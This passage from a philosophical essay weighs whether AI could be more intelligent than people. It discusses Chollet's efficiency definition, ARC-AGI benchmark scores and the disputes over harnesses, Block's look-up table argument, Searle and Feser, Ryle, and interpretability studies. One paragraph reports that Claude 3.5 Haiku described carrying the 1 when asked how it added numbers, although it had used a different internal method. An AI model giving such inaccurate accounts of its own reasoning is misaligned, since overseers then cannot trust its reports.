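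They find Chollet's definition too narrow because learning is only one of the many abilities that make up human intelligence. By their definition, someone who learns slowly but can solve new kinds of problems would be intelligent. The mathematical proofs of 2026 are therefore stronger evidence of intelligence by their definition than by Chollet's. A model could not have memorised solutions that nobody had found, but the proofs show little about how efficiently it learned mathematics.

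Novelty is a matter of degree, however. A familiar method may solve an open problem, and almost any new task resembles an old one in some way. Chollet's generalisation difficulty is meant to measure how new a task is, whereas Gignac and Szodorai require the test to be novel but leave the degree of novelty to judgement.

Pei Wang, whom Gignac and Szodorai quote, defines intelligence as the ability of an information-processing system to adapt to its environment when it has insufficient knowledge and resources. By this definition, a doctor needs intelligence in an emergency, with half the test results and no time to look anything up, but would not need any with a complete list of right answers and time to consult it. Gignac and Szodorai approve of "insufficient knowledge", because it implies that nobody has trained the system on the problem, but they think that too many different things can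 lead to adaptation. Wang also counts shortages of time and memory, which Chollet mentions only as possible additions to his formula.

### Puzzles for people and machines

Chollet designed a test to go with his definition. The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1, consists of puzzles on coloured grids. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, which would be comparable to a person's.) For each puzzle, the test-taker sees about three pairs of grids and has to work out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid and draw the result from scratch. The rule might be to complete a symmetrical pattern, to slide a red shape until it touches a blue one, or to pick out the shape that appears most often.

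The puzzles require no words or general knowledge. They assume only what psychologists call core knowledge, which people seem to be born with: a sense of objects, agents with goals, small numbers and simple geometry. Every puzzle is different, and Chollet kept 200 of the 1,000 private so that neither a program nor its developers could prepare for them. He aimed to keep prior knowledge and experience roughly equal, so that differences in score would reflect intelligence.

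The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, released a harder version in March 2025. The foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that a puzzle takes people about 300 seconds on average in version 2, compared with 30 seconds in version 1. OpenAI's model o3 scored 3.0% on version 2 in May 2025. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had reached 90.4% by July 2026, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. In September, OpenAI reported 95.0% for its new model, GPT-6 Astra, in its own table.

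The foundation suspects that part of this progress came from training on similar puzzles. A developer can have a model invent puzzles of the same type and solve them, check the answers by computer, train the model on the correct solutions, and repeat this millions of times. The foundation's evidence includes a passage of reasoning in which Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, the colour code the puzzles use. The model had received only grids of numbers, and nobody had mentioned ARC-AGI or colours. The foundation thinks that its puzzles were well represented in the training data, whether or not anyone put them there on purpose.

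### Scoring efficiency against people

*Beyond Answers, Traces, and Efficiency* (2026) points out that versions 1 and 2 mainly score whether an answer is correct. Version 3, released in March 2026, also scores how efficiently the test-taker finds the solution. It consists of 135 small games on a 64-by-64 grid, 110 of which the foundation keeps private. The player can press a few keys or select a cell, and nobody explains the controls, rules or aim. An easy opening level lets players discover the basics, and later levels combine them in new ways.

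Ten members of the public tried each game. The foundation kept a game only if at least two of them finished it at the first attempt, and this is what it means when it says that people can solve 100% of the games. For each level, the human baseline is roughly the median number of actions among the people who completed it. The score for a level, in the form that *VISTA* (2026) gives from the official scoring program, is

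$$S = \min\left(1.15,\ \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2\right)$$

where $h$ is the human baseline and $a$ is the number of actions that the machine used. A machine that uses as many actions as the baseline scores 100% for the level. If it uses twice as many it scores 25%, and if it uses ten times as many it scores 1%. An unfinished level scores zero. Later levels count for more, so in a game of five levels the last has five times the weight of the first.

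Only actions that change the game count, and a machine can compute for any length of time between them. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) equates efficiency in actions with efficiency in learning. This covers only half of the denominator in Chollet's formula, because actions reflect how much experience a player needed in the game but not how much relevant knowledge it started with. The foundation tries to limit that knowledge by making the games unlike existing ones and the private games unlike the public ones.

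The main verified scores on the games reserved for testing commercial models were as follows:

| Date | Model | Set-up | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Standard | 0.50% |
| By July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Standard | 7.8% |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | Standard | 30.2% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Standard | 62.7% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Provider Adapter | 99.9% |

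The 0.50% figure comes from the April revision of the foundation's paper. At launch, the best score was 0.37%, under a stricter rule that compared machines with the second-best human player, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*.

### The dispute over harnesses

Astra's two scores differ because of the harness, the software that connects a model to a test. The harness shows the model the current screen, passes its move to the game and determines how much of the past the model can still see.

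With the standard harness, a model can carry forward only the visible notes it keeps. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes the Provider Adapter, which also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long conversations so earlier work stays available. Switching to the adapter makes more difference than switching from no reasoning to a lot of it. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 96.7% in the adapter with its reasoning effort set to "none", well above its best score in the standard harness.

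A person who forgot all her thoughts after every move, except what she had written on a notepad, would probably need many more moves to finish a game. Her poor score would be partly due to her memory, not just to slow learning. OpenAI made a similar complaint in July in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), which describes a game in which no leading model had got past the first level on the official leaderboard. GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels once OpenAI let it keep its reasoning and condense old material. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* gives the model's overall score as 38.3% with these settings and 7.8% without them. The two figures may not come from the same games, since 38.3 is nearly five times 7.8 and OpenAI claims only a tripling in its title.

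The foundation had good reason to distrust harnesses, because they are another way to add skill without adding intelligence. Researchers at Duke University built one around Claude Opus 4.6 after studying a few public games. It raised the model's score from 0.0% to 97.1% in a variant of one game, but in another game the score stayed at 0.0%. Much of the credit for the first result presumably belongs to the researchers, as it does to the engineer who solves the IQ question and writes the program.

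Chollet distinguishes between harnesses by their purpose. He rules out those built for the test or containing knowledge of its format, but accepts general settings that every customer can use, if the developer reports them and their cost. By this standard, Astra's 99.9% is legitimate. Many people compared it with Sol's 7.8%, but the two scores are not like for like because Sol's came from the standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% with that harness.

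Scores also depend on how a game is presented. *DiG-bench* (2026) turned five of the public games into text and gave them to Gemini 3.1 Pro, whose preview version had scored 0.40% on the official leaderboard. The model completed every level, averaging 29 steps per level compared with 47 for people. The text games were not exact copies, and the public games are easier than the private ones, so the result does not show that the original score was wrong. People may also have lost an advantage when they could no longer see the shapes. Still, the result suggests that much of the early gap came from difficulty with spatial layouts rather than slow learning. The foundation had argued that perception was not the obstacle, since the Duke harness let a model succeed with the same screens, but a model that succeeds with help may still have difficulty with the screens.

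### What the foundation concluded

With the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. The foundation had expected people to remain more efficient than machines even after machines could finish the games. It now says that leading models tend either to miss how a game works or, once they understand it, to play about as efficiently as people. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, Greg Kamradt, the foundation's president, describes Astra as "effectively reaching human parity on the benchmark".

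That may understate the result. The baseline for each level leaves out people who failed to complete that level, and they would score zero on it, so most of the people tested would probably score below 100% across the whole set.

ARC Prize nevertheless does not claim that Astra is AGI, which it defines as the ability to acquire any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can. The games are short and have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of what people learn. According to Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*, Chollet said in the spring that rapid gains on version 3 would be real progress towards AGI. The foundation thinks that Astra made such progress.

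A later result shows how much scores depend on the model and the test conditions. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (November 2026) reports a score of 16.53 on the hidden games of the foundation's open competition. Entries must run without internet access, so they cannot use a model like Astra, which runs on its owner's computers.

### Does slow learning matter?

Chen and colleagues hold that language models already have general intelligence, and they deny that slow learning counts against it. They argue that a chess master who took ten years to reach that level is as good a player as one who took a single year. Elisa Freschi quotes this passage and rejects it in a comment on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* She thinks language models learn from so much more data than children do that the easiest explanation is that children recognise patterns while the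 models rely on sheer quantity. David Duffy replies in the same discussion that nobody denies this difference in data, but it may not mean that children and models learn in fundamentally different ways.

The example shows that the two masters are equally skilled at chess, which Chollet would accept, but not that they are equally intelligent. If both took up Go, most people would expect the one who had mastered chess in a year to improve faster.

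But suppose that from now on the two masters learn Go, bridge and accountancy equally fast. It would then be odd to call one of them less intelligent today because of a slow ten-year start. Language models may be similar. Their training takes billions or trillions of examples, but a trained model can work out the rules of an unfamiliar game within a few dozen moves, without any change to its weights.

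The score from Chollet's formula therefore depends on what counts as the learner. If the learner is the training procedure, which starts with a blank network, the experience is enormous and the score is tiny. If it is the trained model, the training is part of its starting state, and only knowledge relevant to the new task counts as priors. In 2019 Chollet treated a trained network as the frozen product of an intelligent process. That was reasonable for a network that could only repeat what it had learned, but it fits less well now because, according to the foundation, reasoning models such as o1 and o3 have some ability to adapt to new problems.

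### Evolution as training

Someone could also object that the comparison with children is unfair to machines, because a child's brain is the product of hundreds of millions of years of evolution, which might count as training.

Chollet replies that evolution can pass on very little. It works through the genes, and it can record only features of the world that affected survival or reproduction and stayed the same for a very long time. People share most of their inborn knowledge with other primates, and nobody inherits knowledge of chess or law, whereas a language model's training includes a great deal of both.

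This reply works for knowledge but less well for the ability to learn. Evolution also gave people efficient ways of learning, which Chollet counts as intelligence rather than prior knowledge. A defender of machines can argue that if training has given a model efficient ways of learning, these should count towards its intelligence too, and only the facts and solutions it absorbed should count as priors. Chollet admits that the boundary between learning ability and knowledge is partly subjective, because knowledge itself makes learning easier. Nobody has a good way to separate the two in a language model, which acquires both from the same text.

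### Practice on similar puzzles

Even if the trained model is the learner, its developers may have prepared it for the test. Anthropic developed Claude Opus 5 after version 3 and its format were public, and the model scored nearly four times the previous record. The foundation attributed the gain to better reasoning. The Decoder suggests training on similar puzzles could also have contributed, though there is no evidence that Anthropic trained on the actual games.

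Guanghan Ning's Witness, a private set of puzzle games, offers a partial check. Opus 5 improved much less over its predecessor, Opus 4.8, on Witness than on version 3. In a game with common mechanics, Opus 5 wrote out the hidden rules before its first move. In a game that combined rules in a less familiar way, it did worse than Opus 4.8. Ning thinks this pattern fits training on games of the same type, but his test cannot show what Anthropic used in training.

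If that is what happened, the test is at fault and the definition still holds. In the formula, practice on similar games raises the priors and lowers the generalisation difficulty, so an accurate score would fall even as the leaderboard percentage rose. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) makes the related criticism that such tests may measure aptitude at one class of puzzle rather than general intelligence.

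Many of the human players had presumably also spent years on video games, and nobody adjusts their results for that practice. The best remedy is to give both sides tasks that neither has practised. Chollet suggested in 2019 that an independent judge could take a game that developers had trained a system to play, invent variants that required new ways of playing, and measure how much experience the system needed to master each one.

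### How the four cases come out

The pocket calculator's superiority at arithmetic does not count as intelligence under this definition, because the calculator has the whole solution built in and learns nothing, like the pre-programmed system in the table. Gignac and Szodorai would reach the same conclusion because multiplication is not a novel goal for the calculator, and Wang would because it already has all the knowledge it needs.

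A superhuman Go program is a product of learning, but on Chollet's account the finished program has only a skill. Any intelligence belongs to the procedure that trained it, which has little because such procedures use far more games than a person could play in a lifetime. A champion who loses to the program is therefore still the more efficient learner.

The look-up table machine is the extreme case of skill that is supplied by a machine's makers rather than learned. However large the table is, the machine cannot handle anything that its makers left out. A big enough table is extremely intelligent by Legg and Hutter's definition but has zero intelligence by Chollet's.

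For a frontier language model, the answer depends on what counts as the learner. If it is the untrained model, it needs far more data than a child does and is less intelligent than people, even where it outperforms them. Once trained, however, Astra learns the games of version 3 with fewer actions than most of the people who completed them, although practice on similar games may explain some of that advantage. If it could learn a new trade or the customs of an unfamiliar workplace just as quickly, a defender of the efficiency view who counts the trained model as the learner would have to call it more intelligent than the people it worked with.

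## Intelligence as a matter of how the answer is produced

A pupil who copies every answer from her neighbour may get full marks in algebra without knowing any. If the teacher finds out, he will no longer think she knows algebra, although her answers are still correct. Some philosophers think that machines should be judged in the same way. On their view, correct answers are never enough for intelligence, because it also matters how the system produces them. A machine that produced them in the wrong way would have no intelligence, so it could not be more intelligent than people even if it outperformed them at everything.

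### The look-up table argument

In 1956 the computing pioneers Claude Shannon and John McCarthy pointed out that a machine could in principle pass Turing's conversation test by looking up each reply in a kind of dictionary, which few people would call thinking. They concluded that a definition of thinking must involve "the manner in which the machine arrives at its responses". The computer scientist Drew McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, quotes this remark and credits the philosopher Ned Block with the first thorough analysis of the idea.

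In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Block argues against defining conversational intelligence as the capacity to reply sensibly to any series of remarks. He imagines programmers who list every possible hour-long typed conversation in which one side's replies are all sensible. When someone types a sentence, the machine finds the listed conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types its second sentence. When the person answers, the machine finds the conversations that begin with those three sentences and types the fourth sentence of one of them, and so on.

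The argument runs as follows:

1. There are only finitely many conversations that people could type in an hour.
2. A long enough list could therefore contain a sensible reply to anything anyone might type in that time.
3. A machine with this list and a simple search procedure would have the capacity to reply sensibly to anything for an hour.
4. The machine would have no intelligence, because all it does is match strings of letters.
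5. So the capacity to reply sensibly does not guarantee intelligence.
6. An intelligent person could have the same capacity, so the difference between her and the machine must lie in how they produce their replies.

Block's argument does not depend on the hour limit or on typing. He points out that an intelligent Martian might have eyes like film cameras, which send the brain a series of pictures made of black and white dots. The number of possible pictures is finite, so programmers could in principle list every sequence of them, with a suitable movement for each, and use the list to control a robot.

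The argument depends mostly on step 4. Block supports it with a story about Jones, who plays two chess grandmasters at once and does brilliantly against both by copying each one's moves and playing them against the other. Once people know this, they no longer treat his games as evidence that he is clever. Similarly, if the machine makes a good pun, one of the programmers thought of it.

Block does not think the same is true of every machine, even though people design them all. If engineers gave a machine general methods for learning and solving problems, its intelligence would be its own, just as a child's intelligence is her own although her parents produced her. He also thinks that a table that arose by cosmic accident would be just as unintelligent, because its processing would still be so elementary.

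Block rules out one way of producing sensible replies as intelligent, but he doesn't require a machine to work as people do. If Martians behaved like us and traded with us but had very different psychological mechanisms, he thinks it would be crude chauvinism to deny that they were intelligent. So on his argument, showing that a language model works differently from a brain doesn't establish that it lacks intelligence. He also uses "intelligent" to mean having thought or reason at all, not the sense in which one person is more intelligent than another.

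### Does it matter that the machine is impossible?

Nobody could build the table, even for short replies. If replies were 100 characters long and used 30 symbols, there would be 30<sup>100</sup> possible replies, or about 5 × 10<sup>147</sup>. Leaving out the gibberish, which is most of them, doesn't help much. Block supposes that there are 10<sup>15</sup> meaningful sentences of 20 words and that an hour's conversation contains 100 of them, which gives 10<sup>1500</sup> conversations. McDermott allows up to 500 characters per turn, mostly in common words, and estimates that the machine would have to handle about 10<sup>367</sup> inputs at each turn. Over 50 exchanges, the table would need more than 10<sup>17,000</sup> entries.

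This does not matter if the table is meant to refute a definition of intelligence as the capacity to reply sensibly, because a definition has to hold in imaginary cases too. Block makes this reply, and Tim Maudlin made it again in 2026 in the Daily Nous discussion of the article by Chen and colleagues. Maudlin accepts that the table would be larger than the visible universe but calls this "beside the point". The table is meant to show that producing good answers and being intelligent are different things.

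However, an impossible machine is no counterexample to the weaker claim that, in the actual world, anything that can talk sensibly about any subject for an hour is intelligent. Similarly, footprints in fresh snow are good evidence that someone has walked there, even though a freak wind could in principle have carved them. Jack Copeland and Diane Proudfoot, whose reading McDermott describes, think Turing intended only this weaker claim.

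Maudlin adds that language models now prove that an unintelligent system can give mostly good answers without being larger than the universe. This assumes that language models are unintelligent, which Chen and colleagues deny, so he needs a separate argument for that assumption.

Defenders of the behavioural definition could also amend it. The philosopher Daniel Dennett suggested to Block that intelligence is the capacity to reply sensibly by a method whose demands don't grow exponentially as the conversation gets longer. This excludes the table, but Block replies that anyone who accepts the amendment also concedes his main point, because the new condition is about what happens inside the machine. He is right about that, since anyone who dismisses the table because of its size is no longer judging it by its answers alone.

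### Could the table be intelligent?

McDermott instead questions step 4 by asking where the table came from. He agrees that if actors had recorded all of Aunt Bertha's replies in advance, the machine would only be passing on their thoughts after a delay. But suppose scientists one day write a program that models her thinking well enough to hold a conversation. McDermott says that if no such program is possible, there is little left to discuss.

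In an hour, the program can go through only a finite number of states. Another program could therefore work out in advance what the first would do for every possible input and store the results in a table. Programmers often do this on a small scale, because looking up a result can be faster than recalculating it. McDermott argues that if the original program had beliefs, the table would be an optimised version of it, and we should attribute the same beliefs to the table. So we can't rule out that the table is intelligent.

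One answer is that optimisation can remove the work that deserved the credit. A student who calculates a square root does work that a student who looks it up in a table does not, even if a computer filled in the table by the first student's method. Similarly, in McDermott's story, any thinking might have happened while the other program compiled the table, and the conversation would only replay it.

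But this answer depends on a clear distinction between working something out and moving from one stored state to the next. As McDermott points out, any computer that runs for a limited time moves through a finite set of states, and one can draw them as a tree like the table's. Anyone who thinks the program could be intelligent but the table could not has to say which steps make the difference. Block says the table lacks the necessary "richness", which may involve applying abstract principles of learning and problem-solving, but he admits he can't say much more. His argument is therefore more convincing about the table than about any machine that does some work of its own.

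### Symbols and their meanings

John Searle's argument in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980) applies to every computer program. He imagines a man who knows no Chinese sitting in a room with a book of rules for answering questions in Chinese. The rules identify the characters only by their shapes and tell him which ones to send out in reply. People outside receive sensible answers, but the man doesn't understand a word. Searle concludes that handling symbols according to their form (syntax) is never enough for meaning (semantics). Since a program provides only syntax, he argues, running one cannot be enough for understanding.

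The usual reply is that the man is only one part of the system, and the whole room might understand Chinese even if he doesn't. Searle answers that if the man memorised the rules and worked outdoors, he would be the whole system and still wouldn't understand Chinese. Block is less strict than Searle and thinks that some systems that only manipulate symbols are intelligent, provided that the causes and effects among their internal states match those among a person's mental states.

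In *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence* (Catholic World Report, 2026), Edward Feser uses Searle's distinction against Chen and colleagues. He says their definition of general intelligence is too broad to distinguish real intelligence from an imitation. A miner who defines gold as a yellow metal can't use this definition to prove he has found gold rather than pyrite. Feser thinks intelligence consists in forming abstract concepts, combining them into propositions and reasoning logically from one proposition to another. He considers ability at mathematics or science a result of intelligence rather than intelligence itself.

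Feser compares AI to stage magic. However good Penn and Teller's tricks are, nobody wonders whether they are performing real magic, because they use sleight of hand and illusion. Feser thinks AI developers similarly use methods that can only simulate intelligence, because their programs respond to the physical form of words and not to their meaning. In his view, more data may make the simulation more convincing but won't turn it into real intelligence.

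Feser's argument is weak in one place, as the first reader to comment on the essay noticed: he offers no useful way to distinguish real intelligence from a very sophisticated simulation. A chemist can tell the miner how gold differs from pyrite. Feser likewise needs to explain what is missing when a machine draws correct conclusions from new premises, and "grasp of meaning" only names it. Saying that a computer responds only to physical properties is not enough either, because neurons respond to electrical and chemical signals and don't understand English. Feser can accept this comparison because he has argued elsewhere that human thought is not entirely physical, but sceptics who think that the brain does all our thinking need another answer.

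Some simulations are also real instances of what they simulate. A computer that simulates a pocket calculator really does add, whereas a simulated storm makes nobody wet. Feser's argument works only if reasoning is more like a storm than like addition, and the comparison with stage magic relies on this assumption without supporting it.

### Does a known mechanism explain intelligence away?

Chen and colleagues judge machines by their behaviour, as they would judge people. In *AI and the human mind*, a reply published in *Nature*, Vannacci (2026) objects that this treats people and language models as comparable black boxes. Scientists don't fully understand how human minds work, and the concept of intelligence was originally based on human intelligence. Engineers, by contrast, design language models and know that they work by predicting tokens. Vannacci thinks this mechanism already explains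 a model's behaviour, so there is no need to suppose that the model understands anything. On this view, establishing that a machine had general intelligence would require evidence that its known mechanism could not fully account for what it did.

This would be a strange test to apply to people. If neuroscientists fully explained human behaviour in terms of brain cells, the test would imply that we no longer needed to call people intelligent, but most people would say the scientists had explained how intelligence works. "It predicts the next token" also describes what a model produces more than how it produces it. To predict the next token after "347 + 702 =", a model might recall the answer, guess or add the numbers, and Vannacci himself says that the steps are difficult to retrace.

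Maudlin makes a more modest version of the objection. He agrees that people infer intelligence as the best explanation of behaviour, but says they should take account of everything else they know. A quick look is usually enough to tell that an apple in a shop grew on a tree, but not if the shopper knows that many people have been working hard to make convincing imitations. Similarly, a good essay from a student with no phone is evidence that she thinks roughly as the reader does. The same essay from a computer is weaker evidence, because a large team of engineers built the computer to produce that kind of writing.

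Maudlin's point justifies caution, but a system's origin is only part of the evidence. Researchers can also examine a language model's internal workings, much as a suspicious shopper can cut the apple open.

### Ryle and flexible dispositions

In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), Gilbert Ryle argues that to call an action intelligent is to say something about what the person can do and tends to do. He rejects the idea that intelligence lies in a hidden process. Block quotes him as saying that the inquiry is into "capacities, skills, habits, liabilities and bents", "not into causes".

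Ryle attacked the theory that an intelligent action needs an earlier act of thought to guide it. On this theory, a chess player, for instance, would first have to consider some rules and then apply them. But people can also consider rules intelligently or stupidly. If considering them intelligently required another act of thought, the series would never end, and nobody could begin to act intelligently.

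Ryle did not think that a good result was enough to show intelligence, since one bull's-eye may be luck. A skilled marksman also copes when the wind changes. Ryle also distinguished intelligence from habit. Someone acting from habit does the same thing each time, whereas a mountaineer crossing icy rocks tests his footholds, watches for trouble and learns from each step. For Ryle, the mountaineer's intelligence consists in this range of flexible responses.

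This account has a practical advantage, because people can observe flexibility but not another person's thinking. But it has trouble with Block's table, which would respond as flexibly as Aunt Bertha for as long as the conversation lasted. Ryle could point out that the table runs out after an hour and never learns anything it could use the next day. Block would reply that people also die, and that in principle the programmers could make the table long enough for a lifetime. Ryle would then have to call the table intelligent or accept that intelligence depends partly on inner workings.

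Ryle's regress argument shows that intelligent action can't always depend on an earlier act of considering rules. Block requires only that some sufficiently rich process produces the behaviour, and this process need not be something that the person does, well or badly. One can therefore accept Ryle's argument and still think that the inner workings matter.

### How much testing can show

If the inner workings matter, testers would like to know whether they can infer them from behaviour. Maguire, Moser and Maguire (2020), in *Are people smarter than machines?*, prove that no finite number of questions can settle even a much simpler matter with certainty. Suppose that a black box answers 1 or 0 to any string of symbols. An observer wants to know whether it always gives the right answers for some set *A*, such as the even numbers. She may ask as many questions as she likes, and choose each one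 in the light of earlier answers, but she has to stop at some point and decide. The proof shows that she will be wrong about some possible box:

1. If she rejects every box, she is wrong about the one that always answers correctly.
2. Otherwise, there is some box *g* that she accepts after asking questions *x*<sub>1</sub>, …, *x*<sub>n</sub>.
3. Choose a question *y* that she did not ask.
4. Let *f* be a box that gives the wrong answer to *y* and otherwise answers exactly as *g* does.
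5. She asks *f* the same questions, gets the same answers and accepts it too, although it is wrong about *y*.

A box that correctly sorts every number a tester tries into odd and even may still call 1,000,002 odd. Maguire and colleagues conclude that one can never tell from past behaviour whether a system "is doing something smart".

The proof rules out certainty, but tests can still support a probable conclusion. The same limit applies to people, since no finite number of sums can prove that an accountant will never make a mistake, yet firms reasonably hire accountants. Correct answers to a random sample of questions can make a high error rate very unlikely. A box that gave wrong answers to 1% of all questions would have about one chance in 23,000 of getting 1,000 randomly chosen questions all right. Maguire and colleagues accept that tests can justify great confidence, and that people regularly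 recognise intelligence in one another after a short exchange.

They say that a good test needs unpredictable questions from many areas, with later questions that build on earlier answers. Joseph Weizenbaum's ELIZA, a 1960s program that imitated a psychiatrist, shows why such questions are needed. According to Block, if someone typed "My father is afraid of everybody", it picked out the word "father" and might ask what else came to mind about him. This was enough for Weizenbaum's secretary to ask him to leave the room so that she could talk to it alone, but people who set out to explore its limits were rarely fooled for long.

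Behaviour can also rule out particular mechanisms, at least with high probability. There are nearly 10<sup>40</sup> ways to choose two 20-digit numbers, far more than any real computer could store. If a machine correctly adds randomly chosen pairs of such numbers, it cannot have been retrieving complete answers. Block's table is impossible to build, and although this doesn't rescue the definition he attacked, it makes good answers to enough new questions strong evidence against pure retrieval. Such answers don't show which general procedure the machine used, however, because different procedures can give the same results.

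### Inside the models

Researchers have begun to trace these methods directly. In 2025 Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small language model, adds 36 and 59, and found two paths that work at the same time. One path estimates the rough size of the answer, in the low nineties. The other deals only with the last digits. It contains a component that responds when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, so the answer must end in 5. Together, the two paths give 95.

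The second path is a look-up table, as the researchers call it, but it is tiny compared with Block's. It needs to cover only 100 pairs of last digits, and the model combines what it retrieves with a separate estimate. Schoolchildren also remember that 6 and 9 make 15 and use this fact in longer sums. The model used the same component in other settings, such as working out the year of a journal from its volume number. This is evidence that the procedure is more general than a list of memorised sums, though it includes some retrieval.

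When the researchers asked the model how it had done the sum, it described carrying the 1, as taught in schools. It had presumably learned this explanation from people's writing, separately from its own method. A model's account of its reasoning is therefore poor evidence of how it reached an answer. The tracing is also limited, because the researchers studied a simplified copy of the model's workings and reported satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the requests they tried.

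Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, studied a model with much less general knowledge. They trained it on simulated orbits of planets until it could predict a planet's next position very accurately, even in solar systems it had not seen. They then trained it further to predict the force acting on each planet, and used a program to find the formula that best fitted its predictions. If the model had learned Newton's law of gravitation, the formula should have matched that law. Instead, the formula was nonsensical and differed for each sample of solar systems.

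This model could predict new orbits, so it was not simply retrieving them either. It seems to have relied on rules that worked for predicting positions but did not carry over to forces. The result shows that very accurate predictions can come from something less general than the law that produced the data. It does not show that the model had no intelligence, since Johannes Kepler described how the planets move without knowing the law of gravitation. It also does not show how a large language model would do, because this model had learned only about orbits.

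Neither model matches Block's table, and neither supports the assumption that a system with correct answers must have found the general principle behind them. Real models can mix stored facts, rough estimates and rules of limited scope, and the mixture may differ between tasks. Someone who thinks intelligence depends on how answers are produced will have to look at many tasks before judging a whole model.

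### What follows for the four cases

A pocket calculator follows a general procedure for multiplication, so Block's argument against the table does not apply to it. But the procedure is fixed and deals only with numbers, and it has little of the richness he thinks intelligence needs. Searle and Feser would deny that the calculator has any intelligence.

The superhuman Go program is a harder case for Block. It chooses moves by evaluating positions and looking ahead, and it can respond well to positions that nobody has stored, so it might have a little intelligence, confined to one game. For Searle and Feser, the program is another simulation, and beating a champion does not make it more intelligent than the champion.

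The look-up table machine is the clearest case of good answers without intelligence. As McDermott says, most people who hear Block's argument agree that the machine is not intelligent, but McDermott is also right that this conclusion is less certain if the table is a compiled version of a program that could think.

Philosophers who hold this view disagree most about frontier language models of 2026. According to Searle and Feser, running a program is never enough for understanding, so no improvement in a model's answers could make it more intelligent than people. Block holds that whether a model is intelligent depends on its internal processes. The experiments of 2025 show processes richer than looking up complete answers, but they cover only small parts of systems much simpler than a frontier model. If a frontier model worked in the right way, that would establish only that it could think.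 Whether it was more intelligent than people would depend on another measure, such as breadth or efficiency in learning.

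## The view that intelligence has no single scale

If Anna swims faster than Ben but Ben lifts heavier weights, nobody can say who is the better athlete without deciding how much each sport counts. Some philosophers and scientists think intelligence is similar. They accept that machines outperform people at some tasks and people outperform machines at others, but they deny that there is always a fact about which is more intelligent overall. On their view, a machine could outperform people at a great many tasks and be neither more nor less intelligent than they are.

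### The ladder and its critics

The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) give the fullest defence of this view in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*. They reject what they call the linear model, which ranks all intelligent beings, at least roughly, from less to more intelligent. Writers who accept it often rank narrow AI, such as a chess program, lowest, followed by AGI, usually at about the human level, and then superintelligence. People who predict an "intelligence explosion", in which machines design ever better machines, also rely on the linear model, because intelligence can't grow exponentially unless it is a quantity.

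Chilson and Schwitzgebel think the human level is a poor point to mark on a single scale of intelligence, partly because it keeps shifting. People treated chess as a pinnacle of intellect until machines mastered it, then decided that mastering chess wasn't enough. This is their weakest argument, since people may revise a standard because they have learned something.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel also call the standard vague. To make it precise, someone would have to list the kinds of task, give each a weight, score a system on all of them and combine the results. The system might then have an intelligence of 3.56 under one model and a very different figure under another that is about as plausible. (Legg and Hutter's formula has the same problem with its choice of reference machine.) The vagueness is serious because, if they are right, intelligence has no agreed unit of measurement. "Tall" is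 vague too, but that matters less because everyone agrees on how to measure height.

Their remaining objection is that the human standard is unprincipled. Apes presumably have general intelligence too, though they can't spell, so why not use them as the standard? People find it easy to learn a language but hard to reason about abstract propositions, and they can keep very little in mind at once. A test built around human strengths will favor humans, just as a test that included echolocation would favor dolphins. A human standard is reasonable when the question is about humans, such as whether a machine can replace an accountant, but that doesn't show that the standard measures intelligence in general.

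All three charges would matter less if a single general intelligence lay behind success at many tasks. Chilson and Schwitzgebel doubt that one does. Picking out objects in a cluttered room takes very complex processing, but they see no reason to group it with solving word puzzles. A measure that leaves out vision ignores a large part of what brains do, but including vision means somebody has to decide how much it counts relative to word puzzles.

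They define intelligence much as Legg and Hutter do, as the capacity to achieve goals in environments by using information, but they don't add up the results into a single score. There are very many kinds of goal and environment, and a system can do well in some and badly in others, so they describe intelligence as having a huge number of dimensions with no correct way to count or weigh them. They include both accumulated skill and the ability to learn quickly, and argue that any weighting of one against the other is arbitrary. If so, there is no fact about whether the breadth view or the efficiency view has the right measure, because each picks out some dimensions and ignores others.

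They replace the ladder with a distinction between familiar and strange intelligence. A familiar intelligence resembles ours in what it does or how it does it, and a strange one does not. Dogs are more familiar than octopuses, and AI is the strangest intelligence people have met so far. Strangeness describes only how little an intelligence resembles ours, so it doesn't rank a machine above or below anyone.

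Chilson and Schwitzgebel also predict that people will probably keep some advantages for as long as their architecture differs from that of AI. This doesn't follow from their definition, because two systems can work in completely different ways while one is better at everything anyone cares about.

### Savants and grab bags

Chilson and Schwitzgebel build on the philosopher Susan Schneider's essay *The Global Brain Argument*, which describes "savant" systems that surpass people in at least one area and fall below them in others. Schneider counts chatbots such as ChatGPT among them. These chatbots are much more general than a Go program, but they have struggled with tasks that most adults find very basic, such as counting. To make one resemble an ordinary person, its developers would have to fix its weaknesses and "dumb down" its strengths. Schneider therefore warns that anyone who expects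 a humanlike machine to arrive before a superintelligent one may be caught off guard.

This warning is compatible with a single scale. A savant system's strengths and weaknesses might balance out at the human level, just as two hikers can reach the same height on a mountain by different paths. Chilson and Schwitzgebel go further and deny that intelligence has a well-defined summit. They also have reservations about the word "savant", which has encouraged stereotypes about autistic people. They suggest that a person who can instantly name the weekday of any date simply has a less familiar pattern of abilities.

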